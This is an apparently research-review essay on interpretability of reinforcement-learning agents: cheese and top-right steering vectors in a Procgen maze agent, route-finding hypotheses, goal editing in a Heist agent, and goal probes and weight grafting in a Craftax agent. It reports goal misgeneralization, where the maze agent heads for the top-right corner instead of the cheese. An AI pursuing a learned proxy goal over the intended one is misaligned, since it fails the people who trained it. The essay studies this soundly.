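| Subtracting it in another maze with cheese in the same place | Less cheese-seeking | Less cheese-seeking | Less cheese-seeking |

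The tolerance of two squares also fits Grietzer's account. Neighbouring activations in this layer are about one and a half maze squares apart, so moving the cheese two squares shifts its pattern by only one or two positions. The old and new patterns therefore probably overlap.

However, Turner found that adding the cheese vector does increase cheese-seeking in seed 0 for the agent trained with cheese in the top-right 6×6 squares, which fits less well. This agent may detect the cheese less strongly than the other, so that a stronger signal still makes a difference, but nothing else in how the two agents responded to the vector suggested this.

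### Why subtraction should hide the cheese

An obvious objection is that the cheese vector's effect is not a discovery about the network. Subtracting *A*(cheese) − *A*(none) from *A*(cheese) leaves *A*(none), so the mouse must act as if there were no cheese. The blog post's answer is that the researchers compute the vector with the mouse at the start but subtract it while the mouse is elsewhere, where the terms no longer cancel this way.

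For many activations it does still hold, however, because each one depends on only part of the image. The difference between the edited activations and those of a maze that really has no cheese is

*D* = [*A*(cheese, *p*) − *A*(none, *p*)] − [*A*(cheese, *s*) − *A*(none, *s*)].

Each bracket is the effect of the cheese on the activations, with the mouse on its present square in one and on its starting square in the other. For any single activation, what matters is which of these things lie in its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it:

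- **The cheese is outside the field.** The cheese has no effect on this activation, so both brackets are zero.
- **The cheese is inside, but both mouse squares are outside.** The activation cannot depend on which of the two squares the mouse is on. The brackets are equal and *D* is zero.
- **The cheese and at least one of the mouse squares are inside.** The effect of the cheese may depend on where the mouse is, so *D* may differ from zero.

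The edited activations therefore exactly match those of the cheese-free maze, except where a single activation can depend on both the cheese and the mouse in its current or starting square.

The exception can arise, for example, with an activation that is 1 when both the cheese and the mouse are in its field and 0 otherwise. If the mouse starts outside the field, the activation's entry in the cheese vector is 0. When the mouse later enters the field, the activation becomes 1 and subtracting 0 leaves it there, although it would be 0 without the cheese. If the mouse starts inside the field and then leaves, the entry is 1 and the activation falls to 0, so subtraction gives −1, although the activation would again be 0 without the cheese.

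How often this can happen depends on distance. The receptive field at the edited layer is 45 pixels wide and a maze square is about 2.56 pixels wide. If the cheese and the mouse are *d* squares apart both horizontally and vertically, then the share of the activations within reach of the cheese that are also within reach of the mouse is roughly

(1 − 2.56*d*/45)²,

ignoring the edges of the board.

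| Separation in each direction | Share that can depend on both |
|---|---|
| 4 squares | 60% |
| 8 squares | 30% |
| 12 squares | 10% |
| 16 squares | 1% |
| 18 squares | 0% |

If the cheese is more than about 18 squares from both the start and the mouse, horizontally or vertically, the edited layer is identical to that of the cheese-free maze, and so is everything after it, including the move probabilities. This is never guaranteed in mazes of 17×17 or smaller.

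These shares are upper limits on the mismatch, because an activation that can depend on both objects may still respond to each separately, which makes *D* zero there too.

### How well behaviour matches

Mini and colleagues compared two sets of arrow plots, one for mazes without cheese and one for the same mazes with the cheese present and the cheese vector subtracted. In seeds 0 and 12, the plots were practically the same. In seed 7, they differed somewhat.

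Seed 12 is a 23×23 maze and seed 7 is 5×5. In seed 7, the mouse is never more than four squares from the cheese horizontally or vertically, so at least about 60% of the activations that can depend on the cheese can also depend on the mouse. This overlap makes it unsurprising that the match fails in seed 7 rather than in seed 12.

Seed 0 appears to be a 13×13 maze with the cheese on the left, the same side as the mouse's starting square. Many activations can depend on both the cheese and the start, so the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that behaviour will match, but it does. The network seems to process the cheese and the mouse largely separately up to this layer, or else the remaining differences have little effect on the later layers.

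The successful transfer to seed 795 is also evidence that the network represents the cheese in roughly the same way whatever walls surround it. The arithmetic alone did not guarantee that the transfer would work. If different walls had changed how the cheese affects the activations, a vector from another maze would not have fully cancelled that effect.

The blog post and the paper differ in emphasis. The blog post says the edited mouse does not behave as if it could not see the cheese. The paper describes hiding the cheese as an important approximation that is "not the whole story". The derivation favours the paper's wording, but measuring the approximation properly would require the same comparison at the decision squares of all 100 mazes, with the cheese removed from the image in one condition.

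The hiding explanation also accounts for how easily the method worked on other agents. Turner had predicted with 80% confidence that it would visibly work on at least seven of the other 14 agents, each trained with a different cheese region. It worked on all the agents that go out of their way for cheese, though less cleanly on the 14×14 agent. The 2×2 agent does so too rarely to give a clear result, and the 1×1 agent ignores cheese even without the vector. The cancellation depends on the architecture, which all these agents share, so the method's success on them is little evidence of what goals they learned in training.

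### Other layers

A reader of the blog post expected the method to work at almost any layer. The reader argued that subtracting the vector from the input image would erase the picture of the cheese, and that the same should happen in later layers as long as the network is still decoding the image. If so, the layer where the method stops working would be where the agent starts to plan.

Turner instead recalled subtracting the vector at all the available layers and choosing this one because it was the only one with interesting results. He thought the vector probably didn't work at other layers, but he hadn't checked recently.

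This is plausible for later layers. Receptive fields grow with depth, so more activations can depend on the cheese and the mouse together. Later experiments showed that in the last layers, the effect of the cheese depends strongly on how close the mouse is. A vector computed with the mouse at the start would then be the wrong one to subtract when the mouse is elsewhere.

It is harder to believe for early layers, where receptive fields are small and the cancellation should be almost perfect. The edit may fail partly because some layers are inside residual blocks, where the skip path can carry the cheese's signal past an edit made between the convolutions. That doesn't explain a failure at the output of an early block, where the whole signal is available to edit.

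Even a clear cut-off would not show where planning starts. The method can fail as soon as the network combines the positions of the cheese and the mouse nonlinearly, and both a search and a narrow rule have to combine them.

### Blinding an agent everywhere

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had already edited the weights of an agent trained on the platform game CoinRun to make it blind to particular objects. They used optimization to find the edits, whereas the cheese vector needs only two runs of the network and a subtraction.

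Editing weights has the advantage that it can remove an object wherever it appears, because convolutional layers share their weights across positions. The cheese vector covers only one position. Turner initially gave his method a 70% chance of performing at least as well as their removal of buzzsaws, one of the game's obstacles. He lowered this to 40% when he realised that buzzsaws move across the agent's field of view, and later raised it to 60% because of other results.

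### A vector for the top-right corner

The cheese vector was the team's only one for some time. Turner tried and failed to find others in January 2023, and a colleague remarked that if the method were as general as Turner hoped, there should be more than one. Turner gave himself a day to find another, and his first idea worked, though he had put its chances at 30%.

The idea came from an observation of Grietzer's. The mouse is more inclined to go to the top right when the highest square it can reach on the right-hand side is closer to the true corner. Turner therefore compared two versions of a maze, the original *m* and a copy *m′* with an added corridor that leads further up. With the mouse at the start and the cheese in the same place in both, the top-right vector is

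*W* = *A*(*m′*, *s*) − *A*(*m*, *s*).

(The paper's formula has the mazes in the opposite order, but its figure caption and Turner's post both use the order given here.) In Turner's experience, the new corner square has to be connected to the rest of the maze.

Across the 100 mazes, adding *W* makes the mouse more likely to head for the top-right corner. In seed 0, the unedited mouse settles at a dead end well below the corner. With the vector added, it goes up in the right-hand column instead of down. The vector usually has less effect in small mazes, and it has none in the 3×3 maze of seed 1.

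A larger edit strengthens the effect only up to a point. In seed 0, half the vector has a minor effect and the full vector a strong one, but five times the vector adds little more. At ten times, the mouse still behaves fairly sensibly. At twenty times, it becomes much more likely to go down or left on every square and no longer behaves sensibly.

Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a priority for going to the top right, and that adding the vector raises it. If so, subtracting the vector should lower the priority, but it has almost no effect. Turner wrote that he wished he knew why.

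The derivation behind the hiding explanation also works with a corridor in place of the cheese, although adding *W* doesn't hide anything. The edited activations, *A*(*m*, *p*) + *W*, match *A*(*m′*, *p*), the activations for a maze that has the extra corridor, except where one activation can depend on both the corridor and the mouse at its present or starting square. Adding the vector therefore has nearly the same effect on the rest of the network as drawing the corridor into the image. Grietzer had already seen that real corridors of this kind attract the mouse.

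This account explains the two failures that puzzled Turner. Subtracting the top-right vector removes a corridor that isn't there, and adding the cheese vector puts cheese where there already is some, so neither edit corresponds to a maze that the mouse should treat differently. The account also explains why the edits don't push the activations so far from their usual values that the network breaks down, which was one of Turner's broader questions. At normal strength and in the original maze, most of the edited values are ones the network would compute for an ordinary image. The account doesn't explain why the network still works with ten times the top-right vector, which corresponds to no possible image.

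Transfer between mazes gives another reason to think that the vector represents a place on the board. The top-right vector from seed 0 works in seed 2. In seed 28, it sends the mouse up and then right, but not quite to the corner. When Turner added the vector from seed 1's 3×3 maze in the much larger maze of seed 60, the mouse went competently to the centre. A 3×3 maze sits in the middle of the board, so its top-right corner is close to the centre of a large maze. A general priority for the top right would have sent the mouse to the large maze's top-right corner.

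The direct test would compare arrow plots for the vector with those for a real corridor, as Mini and colleagues did for the cheese vector and a maze without cheese. The plots can't match exactly inside the corridor, because the mouse can't enter a corridor that exists only in the activations.

Turner also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, so the two effects combined without interfering. Editing the image in two separate places should also do this. An activation exactly matches the one from the doubly altered maze if its receptive field contains no more than one of the cheese, the corridor and the mouse's two squares.

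Turner was excited by how many settings combining vectors might allow. If someone could add or subtract each of a model's *n* independent vectors, strongly or weakly, or leave it out, there would be 5^*n*^ possible settings. In the maze, each vector works in only one direction, so the results support a count closer to 2^*n*^.

### A belief about the cheese or a motivation to seek it?

A commenter on the original blog post questioned the team's description of channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". The commenter argued that moving the cheese should change the agent's belief about where the cheese is, not its motivation. The channel's activations move with the cheese, so they look more like a belief.

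Grietzer replied that the channels seem to feed slightly different computations, so he thought of each as a perceptual gate to a different way of pursuing cheese.

Turner replied partly by defining his terms. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" as shorthand for the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a location in the maze, which is the cheese's location whenever there is cheese. Under this definition, changing the agent's belief about where the cheese is counts as changing its motivation. He added that any motivation must eventually reduce to simple operations that don't look like motivation, and that people will find this strange the first few times they see it.

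The commenter agreed with that, and agreed that editing a belief can redirect the agent, but still objected that it wouldn't give reliable control. A clever agent with complicated plans might respond to a false belief in many different ways, so no one could reliably choose a belief that makes it, say, put the red balls in the blue basket. The commenter thought it plausible that editing the agent's values would allow this kind of control. The classic example would be a utility function, though agents trained by reinforcement learning may not have one.

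Turner conceded much of this. He didn't think retargeting the search would be very practical for artificial general intelligence, and he wasn't mainly interested in controlling such systems by editing their internals. He mainly wanted to understand how learned motivations are structured, so that researchers could design training to produce the ones they want. He also wanted to develop new techniques for steering and interpretation.

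Grietzer's point is a good reason to study what happens after the channels, but it doesn't make the channels themselves motivations. A smoke detector's signal still indicates smoke, even if it triggers a fire alarm under some conditions and a sprinkler under others. Turner's definition is coherent too, but it removes the distinction that matters for the commenter's question about control.

The distinction is hard to test in the maze because the mouse's only known use for the cheese's location is to go there. If the mouse also used the cheese as a landmark, a false belief about its location would disrupt both uses, while a change of motivation would affect only the pursuit. The cheese vector still gives some evidence, and it seems much more likely that the mouse doesn't register the cheese than that it no longer wants it. A mouse that had lost interest in cheese should ignore it anywhere,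 but this mouse ignores it only near where the cheese was when the researchers computed the vector.

Turner's donut analogy has the same ambiguity. He imagines recording a person's brain activity while they watch television and smell a donut, subtracting the activity without the smell, and adding the difference to their brain activity at work. In his version, the person wants to eat more donuts. But they might just smell a donut that isn't there, and whether they looked for it would depend on how hungry they were.

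If the edits mostly change what the network detects in the maze, we learn little from their success about how it chooses a route. A general search and a narrow rule would both ignore cheese that the network didn't detect, and both might respond to a corridor that it detected by mistake.

### The conjecture about language models

The cheese vector led Turner to conjecture that equally simple vectors could deeply change many properties of AI models that matter for alignment, without retraining. For example, someone might run a language model on prompts that invite nice and not-nice replies, take the difference in activations, and add this "niceness vector" to later runs. In early 2023, he gave a 60% chance that the method could quickly remove or modify a language model's values, lowered it to 35%, and then raised it to 65%. Later experiments steered GPT-2 and Llama 2 with such vectors. In 2024,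 Turner claimed credit for the prediction after Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because of an internal edit. That edit strengthened a feature found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express activations as a few active features at a time, so it supports the general idea more than the specific method of subtracting two runs. These successes show that steering is possible in language models, but the original blog post had already treated whether it would work "well or deeply or reliably" as a separate question. The interpretability company Goodfire gives one reason why it may not in *manifold steering*, a demonstration on a Llama model. Adding a vector moves activations along a straight line, but the representations in the demonstration lie on a circle, so a straight path between two of them leaves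 the circle. Goodfire argues that such mismatches are common and that steering should follow the shape of the representation.

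## How does the network turn a location into a move?

About halfway through the maze network, the cheese-tracking channels show where the cheese is. At the end, the network gives each of the five moves a probability. Between these two points, it has to combine the cheese's location with the mouse's position and the walls. If the network searches for a path, it probably does so there.

In 2023, a researcher started with the last convolutional layer of the same 5×5 agent. This layer has 128 channels of 8×8 activations, and only dense layers follow it. The researcher drew two mazes that differed by one wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse had to go up in one maze and right in the other. A channel with similar activations in both mazes probably doesn't carry this difference, so the researcher looked for channels whose activations differed a lot.

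### Channels for "up" and "right"

Channel 121 stood out because it was much more active when the way to the cheese led up. The researcher rotated both mazes to get eight images and added up the channel's 64 activations for each. The sums were 36.7 and 35.3 in the two images where the way led up, and at most 10.4 in the other six.

Adding up the activations ignores their positions on the grid, but the only spatial pattern the researcher found was high values around the mouse. So wherever the network computes the direction, the result is at the mouse's position by the end of the convolutions.

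Channel 73 behaves almost identically for going right. To see how the mouse responds to it, the researcher took 25×25 mazes with the mouse on the decision square and kept those where the channel's sum was above 30:

| Location of the cheese | Right leads to the cheese | Right leads to the corner | Mouse goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training region | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| Elsewhere | 33% | 67% | 98% |

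A high value therefore goes with a move to the right whether or not the cheese is there. For channel 121, the mouse still went up in about 95% of mazes with the cheese outside the training region, and usually missed the cheese. The table probably exaggerates the contrast between the two kinds of maze, because decision squares in training mazes tend to be closer to both the cheese and the corner, and the researcher didn't control for this.

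These are only correlations, so the researcher also tested whether channel 121 causes upward moves. When the cheese is in the bottom-right corner, a signal to go up should mostly hinder the agent. The researcher ran the agent in 1,000 mazes with the cheese there, once normally and once with channel 121 set to zero. The mazes were 15×15 because the agent hardly ever finds cheese in that corner of a 25×25 maze.

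Zeroing the channel raised the success rate from 40% to 52%. In 15.7% of the mazes, the mouse found the cheese only with the channel zeroed, and in 3.5% only with it intact. Some of these differences are due to chance, since each move is drawn at random, but chance alone wouldn't produce a ratio of more than four to one.

The researcher had predicted this improvement, which makes it fairly good evidence that the channel affects the mouse's moves. It is weaker evidence that the channel means "up", because the experiment didn't compare channel 121 with any other channel. Any damage that weakened the mouse's attraction to the top right might also have helped it find cheese in the bottom right. The rotated mazes are better evidence about what the channel means.

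### Adding up the pushes

The researcher hypothesizes that the network contains many components that respond to different inputs, and that each pushes the mouse towards a particular move when active. The last layers add up these pushes. Some components become active for the move towards the cheese in one maze and for the move towards the corner in another, and the mouse goes wherever the total push is greater. Explaining goal misgeneralization would then mean explaining why components such as channel 121 respond to the path to the corner. The researcher guesses that the agent first learned to go to the top right and then to find the cheese, and that training stopped before the old goal had disappeared.

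Other channels also seem to represent directions, though less neatly. Among the ten channels that differed most between the original two mazes, some appear to represent one direction and others two, such as "down or left". The researcher checked only channels 121 and 73 in random mazes.

In the simplest version of the hypothesis, a few of these channels determine the move. The researcher tested something close to this by zeroing the 16 channels that seemed most important for the original pair of mazes. Many arrows in the arrow plot changed, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The researcher concluded that the network spreads the information over many channels.

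The result is compatible with the idea that the network adds up pushes toward each move. The most important channels include some for every direction, so zeroing them together removes pushes toward competing moves and can leave the same move with the largest total. Zero is also an unusual value for some of these channels. One normally has a sum between about 20 and 55, so setting it to zero may disrupt the network in ways unrelated to direction.

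Even if the hypothesis is right, it describes only the last stage of the network's computation. A narrow rule, dead-end filling and a general search could all end with channels that make a particular move more likely.

### Four ways to find the route

Before the maze team published its results, readers who answered TurnTrout's list of questions also guessed how the network might work. Their ideas are easiest to compare in a small maze:

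```
C . . . T
# # . # #
. # . # .
. # . # .
M . . . .
```

M is the mouse, C the cheese, T the top-right square and # a wall. The cheese is directly above the mouse, but the way up from the start is a dead end. The route to the cheese goes two squares right, four up and two left.

One forecaster expected a signal to spread outwards from the cheese and from the mouse. Suppose the cheese's signal moves one open square per round, and each square records the round in which the signal arrives:

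```
 0  1  2  3  4
 #  #  3  #  #
10  #  4  # 10
 9  #  5  #  9
 8  7  6  7  8
```

The mouse has a 7 to its right and a 9 above it, so it should go right. If signals spread from both ends, they meet in the centre after only four rounds. But the mouse's signal must then carry a label for its first move, and the result still has to travel back to the mouse, where the direction channels are active. The forecaster also expected this method to work less well for cheese below or to the left of the mouse, because training rarely required those moves.

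Another forecaster proposed dividing the maze into patches and recording only which openings on each patch's edge connect. For example, the maze above can be split between its second and third columns. In the left patch, the mouse can reach the bottom opening by going right, and the cheese connects to the top opening. In the right patch, the top and bottom openings connect. Merging the patches shows that going right leads to the cheese, without following the route square by square.

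Dead-end filling first fills the ends of the two side corridors and the top-right square. The second round fills the square above the mouse, leaving right as the only possible move. Finding the complete route takes four rounds, but an agent that recomputes its move every turn can stop as soon as the wrong branches next to the mouse are filled.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a similar process in a recurrent network trained on 9×9 mazes. The author watched the network's output develop over 40 iterations on a 33×33 maze. The network appears to mark dead ends as negative and the two endpoints as positive, and both marks then spread along the corridors. At a junction, the spreading pauses until marks have arrived from all but one of the branches. It then continues as positive if any of those marks is positive, and as negative otherwise. The author calls this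 technically a learned optimizer because it can connect any two squares, but notes that its range of goals is very limited.

The last idea is that the network is biased towards the top-right corner, which wouldn't require it to work out a route. In one forecast, some filters push the mouse away from the bottom left and towards the top right, while others discourage moves into walls. This rule doesn't determine whether the mouse goes up or right at the start of the maze above, because both ways are open and both lead towards the top right. At the fork in the top row, it sends the mouse away from the cheese.

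The real network must have more than a simple preference for up and right. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a maze without cheese where the mouse could go up, or go left along the route to the top-right corner. The mouse went left with 96% probability. This is only one maze, but it suggests that the network takes the corridors into account even when the mouse is heading for the corner.

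### What can 15 layers compute?

Each convolution passes information only between neighbouring grid positions. *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (2026) describes a maze solver designed to use this restriction, which applies the same convolutional block repeatedly. The maze agent has only 15 convolutions and no memory, so it can't keep repeating a step until the computation is finished.

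If each convolution moved a signal by one square, the signal would travel 15 squares. Signals from the cheese and the mouse that met halfway would cover 30 squares together, but the bottom-left and top-right corners of a full-size maze are at least 48 steps apart. Dead-end filling has a similar limit, because 15 rounds can't remove a wrong branch that is 20 squares deep. It could still settle forks where the wrong branch is short.

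Recurrent networks avoid this limit by running for longer, which let the one Knutson and colleagues tested solve mazes far larger than those it was trained on. The rule for solving a maze can be very small. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, trained a model with only 18 weights on 30×30 mazes that have a single route. The model applies the same weights to the surroundings of every square, and each step switches off one dead-end square. After 0.13 seconds of training, it solved every test maze. It needed an extension for a harder set of mazes, where the answer depends on each square's distance from the goal.

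The maze agent's 3.5 million parameters are enough for it to fill dead ends, but this would be hard to learn because each layer has its own weights. Training would have to discover the same rule separately in layer after layer, on grids of four different sizes.

This supports Turner's view that search is awkward to represent in a deep convolutional network. He is most clearly right about algorithms like A*, which explores squares one at a time and may need far more consecutive steps than the network has layers. *Gated Path Planning Networks* describes earlier experiments that also support his view. In them, value iteration networks, which repeat a convolution to spread information about value across the map, were much better at path planning than ordinary convolutional networks.

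A network with fixed depth can still find long routes by merging small patches of the maze into larger ones. Each round of merging can double the width of the patches, from 2 squares to 4, 8, 16 and then 32, so four rounds are enough for a 25×25 maze. The grids in the maze network also become coarser with depth, which suits this method.

Merging needs a lot of storage, however. In Procgen's mazes, every second square in each direction is always open, and only the squares between them vary. A patch with 3×3 always-open squares has up to 12 openings on its edge, which form 66 pairs. The network could record which openings connect by using one channel for each pair. A patch with 6×6 always-open squares covers about half the width of a full-size maze and has up to 24 openings. These form 276 pairs, more than the network's 128 channels. The network could spread the information over several grid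 positions or keep only the connections that matter, but training would have to find such a scheme.

The forecaster who proposed merging also thought of a version that needs less computation, in which the network finds connections only within about eight squares of the cheese and otherwise relies on a bias towards the top right. This version, combined with some removal of short dead ends, seems to me the most plausible proposal for a network of this kind.

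It would explain why adding cheese to an empty maze barely changes the mouse's behaviour far from the cheese. It would also mean that the mouse finds its route by a narrow rule when the cheese is far away, and by something more like dead-end filling when it is close.

A fixed-depth network can also compare possible futures. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) cites evidence from the internals of superhuman chess networks that they look a few steps ahead. A network has less need to learn this in a loop-free maze, where it only has to find which branch connects to the goal.

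### The layers nobody has explained

Trim and Grayston looked for the algorithm directly in 2024. They grouped grid positions with similar activations, gave each group a colour, and compared the pictures from different layers. The first convolution mostly detects walls, corridors and corners, as well as the mouse and the cheese. In the second convolution, they saw what might be the start of a flood fill, with "mouse goes right" spreading along one corridor and "mouse goes up" along another.

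The pattern could be the first step of a flood fill, in which a signal spreads from the mouse with a label for the mouse's first move, or it could just describe the mouse's immediate surroundings. These are hard to tell apart because an activation in the second convolution can depend on only a 9-pixel-wide patch of the image, so the mouse's influence reaches at most about one and a half squares in each direction.

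The groups were no longer clear at the layer with the cheese-tracking channels. Trim and Grayston suggest that the network may have deleted short dead ends by then, but they didn't test this.

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) studied another agent trained on Procgen mazes. Its network is simpler and multiplies the outputs of pairs of convolutions instead of using ReLUs. When they disabled its last convolutional layer, the agent still solved the 20 test mazes but took more steps on average, so it must do much of its route-finding outside that layer. The experiment doesn't show how, and the original agent may work differently.

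Seven convolutions separate the cheese-tracking channels from the direction channels in the original agent. Researchers know some of these layers' inputs and outputs. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an explanation of how the layers combine the cheese's location with the walls to produce a direction, or shown how much of the route the earlier layers have already computed.

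One of the forecasters suggested a test maze with two long branches that both end in the top right. The experimenter moves the cheese from one branch to the other while the mouse stands at the fork. A bias towards the corner would produce the same move both times, and filling in only short dead ends would not rule out either branch. If the mouse's preferred move switched with the cheese, the network would have to be tracking which branch leads to the cheese over a long distance.

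## Does goal editing work in agents with several goals?

Cheese is the only thing to collect in the maze, so an edit could change where the agent went but not which object it went for. Testing whether an edit can change the object requires an agent that has to collect several things. If an edit switches the agent from one object to another, and it then finds the new object by itself, the edit has changed something closer to a goal than the apparent location of the cheese.

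A University of Cape Town master's thesis tested goal editing in Heist, another game from the Procgen benchmark. The agent has to reach a gem in a maze where up to three locks block the way. It opens them with blue, green and red keys, always in that order.

The network is similar to the maze agent's, but the researcher gave it five convolutional layers instead of 15 to make it easier to analyse. It failed to learn from a fixed set of a few hundred levels, so the researcher trained it on unlimited new levels for about 800 million steps. By then it had mastered the game, with an average reward of 9.99.

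### The blue key comes first

For the main steering experiment, the researcher built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each of its four arms. The keys were useless, and the agent could walk straight to the gem, but it still took the blue key first 93% of the time.

The agent has apparently learned to pursue keys for their own sake, since a search for the quickest way to the gem would skip them. Langosco and colleagues saw similar behavior in an agent that collected keys it had no chests for. Pursuing keys is evidence about what the agent values, not about how it finds its way, because a search that valued both keys and the gem could produce the same behavior.

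### The same channels for every object

Mini and colleagues had found eleven channels that track the cheese, so the Heist network might have had separate channels for the blue key and the gem. To find out, the researcher recorded a single walk through a T-shaped maze with an object at the end of one arm. For each step, they made four versions of the image, which differed only in whether the object was a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem. They then averaged each channel's activations over the grid.

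The same channels were active in all four versions, but at different levels. During the walk, a channel's four averages rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in one of the later layers and 0.931 in the last convolutional layer. The researcher concluded that the network uses shared channels and marks the current target by how active they are.

High correlations are less surprising than they look, because the maze and the walk were identical in all four versions. Each version also contained only one object to pursue, so the levels could reflect which object the network detects rather than which of several visible objects it has selected as its target.

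### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the activation level selects the target, shifting the level should change the target. The researcher added the same number to every activation in a layer and tried many different numbers in the cross maze. The first convolutional layer is labeled conv1a and the last is labeled conv4a.

| Layer | Number added | Object | How often the agent collected it |
|---|---|---|---|
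| None | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |
| conv1a | Best value tried | Gem | 50% |

The agent mostly kept its ability to navigate, although at extreme values it more often collected nothing. Steering vectors designed to move the agent towards or away from a particular object, the method behind the cheese vector, were far less effective.

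Adding 4.8 everywhere has the same effect as raising the constant in each of the layer's weighted sums by 4.8. The edit is the same in every maze and at every position, so it contains no information about location. When the agent then walks to the green key, the network must be locating the key from the image. With channel 55 in the cheese maze, by contrast, the experimenter chooses the location and the network responds as if cheese were there.

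The result for the green key is therefore good evidence that a simple edit can switch an agent between learned targets. The other results are less consistent. The researcher found the numbers by trial and error, and the table shows only the best of many, so a fresh test might give slightly lower rates. Selecting the red key takes a negative number in one layer and a positive number in another. The gem is hard to select outside the first layer, even though it is the game's final objective. We would expect more regular responses if the network had a single clean input for its goal.

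### Negative values for places still to visit

The researcher then tracked the channels over complete episodes and found that their average activations jumped each time the agent collected an object. Maps of single channels showed strongly negative activations along the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go. When the agent collected an object, the values around that object rose to nearly zero, which raised the channel's average. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. The researcher calls this spatial gating and proposes that the negative values suppress later objectives until the agent has completed the earlier ones.

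This may explain how the edit selects the green key. Adding 4.8 to an average of −12.6 gives −7.8, a value that channel 18 would normally reach only later in the episode, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. The same reasoning fails for the red key. Because that key comes last, selecting it should require a larger positive number, but in conv4a it required −5.8. The researcher is unsure why, and suggests that the signal might somehow wrap around.

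In a more direct test, the researcher clamped the activations to zero in three of the cross maze's four arms. The agent went to the remaining arm every time, though it could still enter the others. It also avoided the clamped arms when the researcher shuffled the objects among the arms. By removing channels from the edit one by one, the researcher found that clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough for a 100% success rate. Leaving out just one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%.

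Clamping these channels to zero provides the best causal evidence in the study, because they often take that value in ordinary play. But the result is ambiguous in the same way as the cheese vector result. In this network, values near zero normally mean that nothing is left to collect in that part of the maze, so the agent may have kept the same goals and avoided the clamped arms because it no longer detected anything to collect there.

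The cross maze is also too simple to show how the agent finds a route. Picking an arm solves the maze, so an agent following a narrow rule of heading towards the most attractive region would do as well as one that searches for a path.

### Reading the target from each layer

The researcher trained linear probes on each layer to predict which object was the current target and which direction the agent should move in. Layers fc1 to fc3 are the dense layers at the end of the network.

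| Probe accuracy for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The researcher thinks the convolutional layers identify the target and the dense layers then turn it into a direction. The middle of the table fits this fairly well, although direction is already about as readable in conv3a as in fc1.

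The probe on the whole of conv1a did no better than guessing, which is odd because thirteen single channels in that layer each detect one kind of object, usually keys, with more than 90% accuracy. A linear probe can ignore irrelevant channels, so it may have failed because of how it was fitted, not because the information was missing. The result for direction in fc3 is also odd, because the agent's move depends on what the network computes there.

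Goals might share channels simply because the network has more to represent than it has channels, so it packs several unrelated things into one. Interpretability researchers call this polysemanticity. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these things, so the researcher trained five on each of two layers, conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as the layer had channels. When the researcher replaced the original activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the agent performed at 99.6% of its original level for conv4a and 102% for conv3a.

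The autoencoder's features behaved much like the channels. Clamping one feature at one position could draw the agent towards different objects, depending on the value it was clamped to. The researcher takes this as confirmation that the network encodes targets by activation level. That may be right, but an autoencoder can also reproduce its input almost perfectly by roughly copying the channels, and the published summary doesn't report how sparse the features were.

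Most of the successful edits to single positions used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The researcher warns that these edits exploit structure in the weights rather than imitate what the network normally does. He or she has a similar worry about adding a number to a whole layer. The same caution applies to the +5.5 in channel 55.

Most of the Heist results also come from one saved version of one network. The pattern of negative values appeared in other versions from the same training run, but individual channels changed between versions. *MultiSTEVE-1s*, a collection of 140 Minecraft agents trained with the same settings but different randomness, could be used to check this kind of finding more widely. It includes over 1,000 versions saved during training.

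### Looking for goals in a Craftax agent

In *Searching for Goals*, Thomas Bush (2025) tried to carry out Wentworth's plan in Craftax, a richer, two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. It earns reward for a long list of achievements, many of which depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. Bush had also worked on *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which found learned plans in a Sokoban agent.

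Bush hoped that so many tasks with shared skills and prerequisites would encourage the agent to reason about goals in a general way. The agent is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 5 million parameters. It processes a buffer of past observations, so it has a memory, unlike the maze agent. Bush trained it with PPO for a billion steps.

Bush planned to find the agent's current goal in its activations and replace it. Bush trained linear probes to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observation were just as accurate, because what the agent can see and what it is carrying usually make its next step obvious. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors did not make it pursue other goals.

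Bush concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. Comparing the probes can't establish this by itself. If the observation nearly determines the next goal, a probe on the observation will do well whether or not the network stores that goal. A better test would use situations where the agent could sensibly do either of two things, because a stored goal would then give the probe on the activations an advantage. The failed steering is more direct evidence, though it covers only one technique.

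The comparison also shows a gap in the Heist study, whose summary reports no probes on the raw image. The next key can be worked out from the keys still on the screen, so 99.3% accuracy doesn't show that the network has chosen a target.

### Grafting weights

Bush had more success with weights than with activations. The method has three steps:

1. Train a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, for instance only for killing cows, and penalise changes to the weights.
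2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Copy the most-changed ones into the original agent and leave its other weights alone.

If *w* is a weight in the original agent and *w*′ the same weight in the retrained copy, the grafted agent has

*w* + *m*(*w*′ − *w*),

where *m* is 1 for the most-changed weights and 0 for the rest.

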